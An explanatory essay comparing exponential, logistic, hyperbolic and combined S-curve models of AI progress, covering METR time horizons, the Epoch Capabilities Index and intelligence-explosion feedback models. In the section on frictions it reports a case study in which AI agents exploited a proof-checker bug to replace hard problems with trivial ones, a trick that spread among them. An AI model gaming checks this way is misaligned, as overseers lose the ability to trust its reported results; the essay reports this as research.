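# J-shaped and combined growth curves as models of AI progress

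## The curves and what each one claims

Growth curves are simple formulas for how a quantity changes over time. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often plot a measure of AI capability against release dates, fit a growth curve to the points and extend it. Many expect an S curve, which rises fast and then levels off at a ceiling. Others expect a J curve, which keeps steepening, or a series of S curves in which each new method lifts progress again before the previous one stalls. These curves often give similar predictions for next year but very different ones for ten years out.

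"AI progress" can mean the capability of AI systems, the inputs that go into them (computing power, money, researchers' time) or their effect on the economy. Spending can grow exponentially while capability grows linearly and productivity barely rises, so the shape of one curve is weak evidence about the shape of another.

### Four shapes and one test

Several growth curves rise in much the same way at first, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. A better test is what happens to the percentage growth rate as the quantity grows.

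In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant rate relative to its size. If x grows at a rate r, then dx/dt = rx and x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is also constant, at about 0.69/r. Money at fixed compound interest grows this way. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line.

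Logistic growth, the standard S curve, adds a ceiling K to exponential growth: dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). GraphPad, which makes statistics software, defines the model as one in which the relative growth rate falls linearly as the quantity rises. The curve steepens until its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then flattens. At 1% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is still 99% of r, and at 10% it is 90% of r, a drop that ordinary noise in the data can easily hide.

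In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so dx/dt = x²/c for some constant c, and the solution is x = c/(T − t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is eight years away, the first doubling takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months, and at year eight the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola can describe only a stretch of history that ends before T. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind of superexponential growth, which is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Some other kinds keep getting steeper without reaching infinity at a finite date.

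Combined S curves add (or, in some versions, multiply) several logistic curves, one for each method or generation of technology. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the airspeed record, where propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they neared their limits and a better technology took over. The percentage growth rate falls as one generation matures and picks up again when the next takes hold. In *Carrying Capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) built a closely related model, a logistic curve whose ceiling also rises along a logistic curve, and applied it to human populations in several countries.

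| Curve | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Shape on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀e^(rt) | Constant | Straight line |
| Logistic (S curve) | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), with inflection at t₀ | Falls towards zero | Nearly straight, then flattens |
| Hyperbolic | x = c / (T − t) | Rises without limit as T nears | Bends upward, vertical at T |
| Combined S curves | Sum of several logistic terms | Falls and rises in turn | A series of bends |

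The series of S curves in the last row is the most flexible model. Closely spaced waves, each larger than the one before, can look like an exponential over a long period, while widely spaced waves look like a staircase with long flat steps. Someone who predicts "a series of S curves" has therefore predicted very little unless they also say when the next wave will start and how high it will go.

### Three meanings of "J curve"

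When applied to AI capability, "J curve" means growth that keeps steepening over the period being discussed. The term does not seem to have a settled technical definition, and writers on AI capability mostly say "exponential", "superexponential" or "hyperbolic" instead. Growth at a constant percentage rate and growth at a rising one both look like a J on a chart with linear axes, so anyone who uses the term still has to specify which they mean.

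The term "J-shaped curve" was first used in biology. In textbook usage, such as JoVE's *Population Growth*, it means the exponential growth of a population with unlimited resources, in contrast to the S-shaped curve that appears when a habitat's limits slow the growth. The Encyclopedia.com entry *J-shaped growth curve* defines it more strictly, as exponential growth that stops abruptly when the season ends or some other limit suddenly takes effect. The formula for this stricter version is the exponential one, dN/dt = rN, with a definite limit on N. Algal blooms and some insect populations boom and bust in this way.

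Any fast-growing quantity could follow the ecologist's J, in which the percentage growth rate stays constant until growth stops. This makes the limit hard to forecast, because even perfect data on past growth would contain no sign of it. On a logistic curve, the rate drops well before growth ends, which gives forecasters some warning of the ceiling.

The productivity J curve is a separate idea from economics, in which measured productivity dips after firms adopt a new technology and rises later.

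### What the AI measures count

The oldest kind of measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which an AI model earns a percentage score. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer tell them apart. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay from 2025, points out that nobody could therefore project the scores of 2027's models, because the tests hard enough to challenge those models did not yet exist.

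METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got around this by measuring tasks in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run an AI model on the tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, adds that the original study drew on three task collections and ran each model about eight times on each task. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest about a working day, so the same scale covers a 2019 model that managed two-second tasks and a 2025 model that managed fifty-minute ones. Nearly all the tasks are tidy problems from software and related technical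 work.

The fitted curve has the form

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon, β the steepness, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is an S curve across tasks of different length for one model. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S, although the shared word "logistic" invites the confusion.

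An 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, h, so the two are not separate measurements. It equals h × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. METR (2026) warns that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), merges many benchmarks into one number per model; Epoch AI lists 41 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that

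score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the whole collection of results, which in the paper came to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An easy test that every new model aces and a hard test that every old model fails then sit on one scale, linked by the models and tests in between.

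ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. It also has no natural zero, so the percentage test doesn't apply. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, because moving the zero point would change that percentage. The slope, in points per year, is the informative quantity for ECI. Time horizon, measured in minutes and hours, has a true zero, so its percentage growth is meaningful.

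### One trend, three shapes

The same run of progress can look like a straight line, a J or an S depending on the measure. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb, which he credits to others, that about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. According to Epoch AI, the best available models gained about 15 ECI points a year after April 2024. At five points per doubling, that is three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase in the time horizon.

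The table below applies that rate over four years. The one-minute starting horizon is invented, and so is the benchmark in the last column, whose difficulty is in the middle of the range.

| Year | ECI points gained | 80% time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 2% |
| 1 | 15 | 8 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 30 | 64 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 45 | 8.5 hours | 88% |
| 4 | 60 | 68 hours | 98% |

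The ECI column rises at a constant rate, the horizon column grows exponentially, and the benchmark column follows an S-curve whose flat top is a property of the test. Ho and colleagues found much the same relation with their own conversion, in which the frontier's straight-line gain multiplied the time horizon by about 7.6 a year. Their result is not much of an independent check, because ECI uses their method and the horizons are again METR's. It does show that modest differences in the estimated capability gain produce large differences in the converted horizon. The 95% confidence interval on their yearly capability gain runs from 0.45 to 0.67 of their units, which converts to between a fivefold and a twelvefold yearly increase in hours.

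Percentage scores cause the most confusion. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a Substack essay, criticizes Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, for drawing exponential curves through four sets of benchmark scores. One of the curves, for a test of professional tasks, was due to pass 100% within about six weeks. The essay is right that an exponential cannot be the correct formula for a score with a maximum, and that a logistic curve suits such data better. It also concludes that the scores are evidence against continuing exponential improvement, but this does not follow, because any score capped at 100% must eventually flatten if models keep improving, even if their underlying ability is growing exponentially.

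The meaning of "exponential" also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line through those values is exponential growth in hours, while an exponential curve through them is a double exponential in hours, which is superexponential because the doubling time shrinks. Two analysts can therefore both report exponential growth in time horizons but make very different forecasts, if one is describing hours and the other their logarithm.

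Whether a curve looks straight or bent depends on the scale. ECI's designers intend equal steps to be equally impressive, but the spacing relies on the assumption that every benchmark's score follows the same logistic form once shifted and stretched. A different assumed form would space the models differently. Hours are more concrete, but human time is an awkward measure of ability. A problem that takes a novice a week may take a specialist an afternoon, and few people would call the specialist's mind many times larger. Switching between hours and their logarithm does not remove a ceiling, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date still reaches it on the same date.

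### Claims about the next few years and claims about the whole path

Suppose a quantity doubles every year at first and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling 1,000 times its present level. After five years, a pure exponential predicts 32 times the present level and the logistic curve gives 31. After ten years, the exponential predicts 1,024 times and the logistic curve gives about 506. After twelve, the figures are 4,096 and about 804. The exponential is very accurate for the first few years and badly wrong later. Someone who extends an exponential trend to 2028 isn't claiming that it will run forever, so pointing out that nothing grows forever doesn't refute their forecast.

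Almost everyone in the debate accepts that a ceiling exists somewhere. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is a polemic against people who invoke S curves to dismiss forecasts of powerful AI, but it grants at the outset that no process can grow forever. On the other side, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons but acknowledges that a plateau is not certain. Past data are compatible with both views. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the same results about equally well, but the curves diverge afterwards.

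People still disagree about when growth will slow and how high the ceiling is. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about a trend's causes should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that means roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of starting date and uses no information about AI beyond the trend's age.

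On a logistic curve, each doubling of the ceiling also delays the inflection point by only one doubling time. If time horizons double every four months, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the inflection point by about ten doublings, or a little over three years. Two people can therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand about how capable AI will eventually become, but by only a few years about when its growth will begin to slow.

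## Theory of self-improving AI: when feedback bends growth upward

The best theoretical case for a J curve rests on a feedback loop. AI systems can do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do the next round of research faster. Each round also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the loop bends growth upward only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining work.

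In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He gave no rate of growth in that passage, and later writers have proposed many.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reviews equations for this kind of growth. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, the number of human computer scientists is fixed, but spending adds AI researchers to their community. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and the doubling time shortens in proportion as the community grows. If spending initially adds one human community's worth of AI researchers a year, the formula reaches infinity in under five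 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years, which is less than five times as long. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation in which growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity, because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Sandberg finds that even slightly increasing returns usually produce radical growth, and adds that economists have tended to pick equations that rule it out.

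### How strong the feedback must be

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show when feedback accelerates progress. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and the one after that, at 18 papers, takes four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, later doublings are shorter still, and the formula reaches infinity at eight months. Each doubling needs more papers than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up if it needs less than twice as many and slows down if it needs more, because each doubling also doubles the number of systems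 writing papers.

The general version needs two quantities. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do, and let R be all the research effort spent so far. Assume that

A = R^r,

where the exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when R doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. In suitable units,

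dR/dt = A = R^r.

The percentage growth rate of A is then r × A^(1 − 1/r). If r is above 1, this rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. A is then proportional to (T − t)^(−r/(r − 1)) and reaches infinity at a finite date T. If r is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, and A eventually grows as a power of time, t^(r/(1 − r)).

Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, and the doubling times add up to a finite total of about 9.2 times the first. At r = 0.8 the factor is about 1.19. The table gives the time needed for various gains, in multiples of the first doubling time.

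| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 32-fold gain | About 1,000-fold | About 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | Same length | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 7.3 | 24.6 | 164 |

The three rows differ by less than a factor of two over the first five doublings, but by a factor of twenty over the first twenty. In the slowing case, r = 0.8, A grows as the fourth power of time. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the curve still looks like a J on linear axes and has no ceiling, so it is not an S curve.

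A feedback loop that slows down can still produce fast growth for a while. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that r is 0.7. The next four doublings then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five together give roughly a 30-fold gain in a bit under a year. Forethought guesses that this is about as much as leading AI systems were gaining each year from software, hardware and spending combined. If r is 3 and the first doubling still takes a month, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth takes about five days.

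### What r might be

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing past software gains with the growth of human effort. Forethought gathers the available figures, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
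| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant, but its 5th-to-95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't rule out a fizzle. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in their quality. The figure also concerns the efficiency of training a system, while the number of automated researchers that fixed hardware can support depends on the efficiency of running one. The estimate in the last row is much weaker. Forethought divided a median improvement of 28% a year across many families of algorithms by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees, and it warns readers to distrust the result. For language models, the systems most likely to automate research, Forethought had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch AI, which pointed to a value at least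 as high as the one for vision.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts or tools, multiply the gains from better training, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might raise it by another factor of two. With these corrections, Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4. But all the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have been making the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware allowed. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is held constant.

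At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At the top, each takes 29% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 3.4 times the length of the first doubling. The estimates therefore make a J curve plausible, but not clearly the most likely outcome. The range is wide because of judgements about hardware that nobody has yet tested directly.

Even an r above 1 must eventually fall. A fixed stock of computers has some maximum useful output, and at that maximum r is zero, because further research achieves nothing. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should lie just above the first systems able to automate AI research. It argues that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible. It also expects training those first systems to take orders of magnitude more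 computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. The argument shows that there is room for improvement above human level but gives no estimate of how much. The earlier AI automates research, the less of that room human researchers will have used up, and the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point.

### Faster than exponential, with or without a date

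The derivation above assumes that feedback is continuous, so any progress immediately speeds up further progress. In a 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much depends on this assumption. He distinguishes growth that is merely superexponential from what he calls singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

He begins with continuous feedback, dx/dt = f(x), where x is some measure of AI capability. Growth is superexponential if f(x)/x eventually exceeds every fixed level. It is singular if the time x takes to reach infinity, ∫dx/f(x), is finite. For the power laws that economists usually use, the two conditions coincide, because dx/dt = x^p meets both whenever p is above 1. Some other functions meet only the first. If f(x) = x ln x, the integral is ln(ln x), which grows without limit, so x grows as an exponential of an exponential but is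 finite on every date. This equation could arise if x were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

This middle zone is narrow for continuous feedback but wide when progress comes in rounds. Each round of AI improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can fit before a given date, and because each adds a finite amount, the total is finite too, however large the gain per round. Singular growth needs generation times that shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, plus a capability measure that grows without bound over those rounds. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their total length is infinite. If the first round takes a year and each later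 round takes half as long as the one before, capability reaches infinity in two years, even if each round adds only a single unit.

| Kind of growth | Requirement with continuous feedback | Example with feedback in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | f(x) proportional to x | Same percentage gain each round, fixed generation time |
| Superexponential but never infinite | f(x)/x rises without limit, ∫dx/f(x) is infinite | Ever larger percentage gains each round, fixed generation time |
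| Singular | ∫dx/f(x) is finite | Any unbounded gains, generation times with a finite sum |

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Improving pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text, takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the slow parts stayed the same.

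Forethought had considered the training-time problem and replied that better software can shorten training. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, for instance, a developer could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This reply is reasonable for a limited number of rounds, but Ord's objection holds beyond that. Suppose that r = 1.2, the first doubling takes a month and no round can take less than a week. The doubling time shrinks to about a week after 12 doublings, a 4,000-fold gain. The continuous formula is a fair guide until roughly then, but the date at which it reaches infinity is meaningless.

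Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity on a finite date. A quantity that grows 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would never do so. A measure of AI progress can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening to AI in general. An infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean perfect reliability at one kind of computer work, but the same system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

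Ord also points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, with ever more copies of researchers who are no more intelligent than before. Real systems could become more intelligent as well, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound. However, much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, so abundant AI labour might not help much where there is no reliable way to score the results.

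### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, by spending far more on it. Thorstad argues that handing the work to AI would not help, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

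The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Without that, a single researcher would keep software improving exponentially forever. The outcome depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Under Moore's law, doubling every two years for 43 years gives about 21 doublings, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which implies an r of about 5. Forethought cites earlier work by Davidson that puts r for computing hardware at 5 to 7, though this may be too high. Returns were therefore far above the threshold even in the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. With human researchers, these returns didn't lead to an explosion because better chips didn't produce more chip engineers.

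Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which combines more hardware with more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a little more than a year would allow 18 times as many AI researchers, the same increase that took semiconductor research four decades. A company could also add that many within hours by moving computers from other work. The calculation covers only the thinking part of research, though, and doesn't measure whether experiments can keep up.

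Thorstad's point is stronger over many rounds of improvement, because r may not stay constant and even a gradual decline could eventually take it below 1.

### Experiments that labour cannot replace

Many AI ideas need testing on large numbers of chips. If computing power for experiments is fixed, a million extra AI researchers may spend their time waiting for results. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Let L be research labour, C computing power for experiments, and let research effort accumulate at the rate

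dR/dt = 2LC/(L + C).

Labour and compute are complements here, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. With C fixed at 1, one unit of labour produces 1 unit of research effort a year. Ten units produce 1.8, and a thousand produce just under the limit of 2, which no amount of labour can exceed. R therefore grows at most linearly, so even with r = 3, A would grow only as the cube of time.

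A milder case is dR/dt = √(LC), in which more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. With C fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 32. Effort then accumulates in proportion to the square root of A, so r must exceed 2 for hyperbolic growth. The threshold for r also rises if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many working at once achieve less than twice as much.

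Forethought mainly replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs double, so research effort doubles and the threshold returns to 1. This works as long as useful experiments stay the same size. Genewein and colleagues expect that even very fast digital researchers will have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for them to finish. Forethought answers that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early, and they might shift towards prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing power.

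Forethought calls the matter open and tries to allow for it by lowering its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. But a single number may not capture the problem. If the inputs are strict complements, extra labour eventually has almost no effect, and a value of r estimated while compute was plentiful doesn't show at what point that happens.

The same mathematics applies to the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that capital and labour are complements at present, so the scarcer one limits output. Labour is scarcer because people can't multiply as fast as machines. If AI became a good enough substitute for workers, machines could build more machines and output would grow exponentially even with no further inventions. If each machine also became better at building machines, growth would be superexponential. A fixed resource such as land would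 bring growth back to exponential, but if land's share of income is 5%, automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

Trammell and Korinek are less confident about a loop confined to research. Automating research alone may speed growth up, particularly if many AI researchers can work in parallel, but growth may stay bounded if some part of research is hard to automate. Their models describe economic output, which could lag well behind AI capability. Still, they suggest that the most dependable route to explosive economic growth is through factories and robots, which a model of software progress alone leaves out.

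### The burden of proof

More broadly, Thorstad objects that believers in an intelligence explosion assume the growth their argument needs. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that its intelligence will then quickly grow by several orders of magnitude, until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and wants correspondingly strong evidence for them.

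He offers world population as a warning. Its growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with fast-growing quantities such as transistor counts. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Research he cites on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration found that computing power increased exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. Ord's work weakens the chess and Go examples. Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential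 rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The other examples are harder to dismiss, but the model of A and R avoids some of the difficulty by measuring how much research a fixed stock of computers can do instead of measuring intelligence.

Bottlenecks are a further reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process can become instantaneous and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. This would rule out a lasting J, but the change could still be large. As Ord notes, tenfold faster progress would fit a decade of advances into each year without changing the basic shape of the curve.

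The evidence for growth was thin when Thorstad wrote. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for using only one example, the gap between Alan Turing and an average person, to support the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines. He argues that a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is no evidence about later returns. Forethought's estimates are better evidence because they cover several fields over years of research, but they have the same weakness, since they measure r over the range that humans have explored and the forecast is about growth beyond that range. Ord also concludes, from a mathematical argument, that returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless the analyst assumes a formula for returns outside it.

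The critique is persuasive against confident predictions of growth through many orders of magnitude. It is much weaker against a forecast of five or ten accelerating doublings, which requires r to stay above 1 only a short way beyond the existing data.

### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that might slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean systems more capable than large organisations of people. For each friction, they also give something that might counter it.

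| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data grows more slowly than models do | Simulations, self-play, improved AI-generated data |
| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy fall short | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods stall before or at human level | New methods, found partly with AI's help |
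| Harder research | Each advance needs more labour or larger experiments | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts fail to form new ones | Learning by interaction, large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation problem | No fast, reliable test of general ability above human level | AI-built tests, AI-assisted human feedback |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or backlash lead to caps on progress | Economic and military rivalry |

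They regard the size of each of these frictions as an open research question. They worry least about research getting harder, since they find it hard to believe that millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference.

The evaluation problem is more damaging to a feedback loop, because the loop depends on distinguishing real improvements from false ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents reported it as cheating. In the model, such effort adds to R but not to A. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI monitors might catch this behaviour, but they have no general solution for systems whose work people can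 no longer check.

The abstraction barrier is more speculative. It is illustrated by a thought experiment in which a modern language model is trained only on text from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. If superintelligence needs new concepts of that kind, AI would have to test them against the physical world. Chemical reactions and living organisms don't speed up when computers do, so progress would then move at the pace of laboratory science.

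### Why the J eventually becomes an S

Infinite growth is not a literal forecast in any of the main models. Genewein and colleagues remark that frictions in finite systems usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the critical date, which produces an S-shaped curve. The hyperbola can still be useful. Sandberg compares it to theories of gravity, which predict orbits very well even though they contain points of infinite density. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the current level, a hyperbola could be the best description of nearly all the growth up to it.

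Ord expects progress to go through four stages. It starts as exponential growth at the speed of human researchers. It then becomes superexponential while AI shortens each round of improvement, and the curve looks like a J. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again but much faster, provided that each round brings a similar percentage gain. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, and only then would the curve look like an S.

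Raising the ceiling adds even less time to the second stage than to a logistic curve, where a thousandfold increase adds about ten doubling times. At r = 1.2, going from a thousandfold gain to a millionfold one takes only twice as long as the first doubling.

The approach to the ceiling may also come with little warning. Ord suggests adding to a superexponential equation the same kind of braking term that turns an exponential into a logistic curve. For the simplest hyperbola this gives

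dx/dt = (x²/c)(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is (x/c)(1 − x/K), which keeps rising until x reaches K/2. On a logistic curve the percentage rate falls from the start, but here it would go on accelerating until a single doubling remained. A slow decline in r would be kinder to forecasters, because the percentage rate would then peak before r had fallen to 1, possibly a long way below the ceiling.

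## The mathematics of combined S curves

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) summarises Kurzweil's view that successive technologies form a cascade of S curves, each steeper than the last, which together produce exponential growth. A cascade can just as well produce a straight line, a J curve or one large S curve, depending on how tall the individual curves are, how far apart they come, and whether they add or multiply.

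### Adding waves

The simplest combination is a sum. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, analysed systems with two phases of logistic growth, which may overlap or follow one another. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, extend the sum to any number of waves:

x(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Here a₀ is the starting level, and wave i has height aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. The wave takes about 4.4wᵢ to climb from 10% to 90% of its height.

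Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, fitted two waves to the population of England. The first adds 5 million people and has its midpoint in 1540, and the second adds 48 million with a midpoint in 1892. They link the first wave's limit to medieval technology and the second's to the industrial revolution. For Japan, on a base of 5 million, they found waves of 28 million around 1537 and 103 million around 1950. Each fit has only one gap between midpoints, so it can't show whether gaps are getting shorter.

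The rising-ceiling model that Meyer and Ausubel later applied to the same two populations is more restrictive. If the growth constant r stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − x/K(t)), where K(t) is the moving ceiling. Each rise in the ceiling raises the growth rate towards r but never above it, so x can't grow faster than an exponential at rate r, however often the ceiling moves. A sum of separate waves has no such limit, because a later wave can be steeper than an earlier one.

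### How height and spacing set the overall shape

If every wave adds one unit and successive midpoints are four years apart, the total rises by a quarter of a unit a year on average, which is linear growth. Its percentage growth rate falls because each wave adds the same amount to a larger total.

The more the waves overlap, the more the combined curve looks like a straight line rather than a staircase. If each wave takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the pace swings between about a fifth of its average and more than twice that average. If each takes four years, the pace stays within about 20% of its average, and if each takes eight, within half a percent. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) recommends timing a new process to be 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. For equal waves, that puts the midpoints about 1.3 times the 10%-to-90% rise time apart, and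 the pace still varies between roughly 60% and 145% of its average.

If each wave is twice as tall as the one before and the gaps are still four years, the total roughly doubles every four years, so growth is exponential on average. This is demanding because each wave has to add more than all the earlier waves together. For example, the fifth adds 16 units when the first four have added 15.

Growth is faster still if the heights double while the gaps between midpoints shrink to 4 years, 3 years, 2.25 years and so on, each three-quarters of the last. The midpoints then converge on a date 4/(1 − 0.75) = 16 years after the first. The totals in the table count each wave at its full height.

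| Wave | Midpoint with steady gaps (year) | Total, equal heights | Total, doubling heights | Midpoint with shrinking gaps (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 9.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 36 | 10 | 1,023 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 76 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 15.9 |

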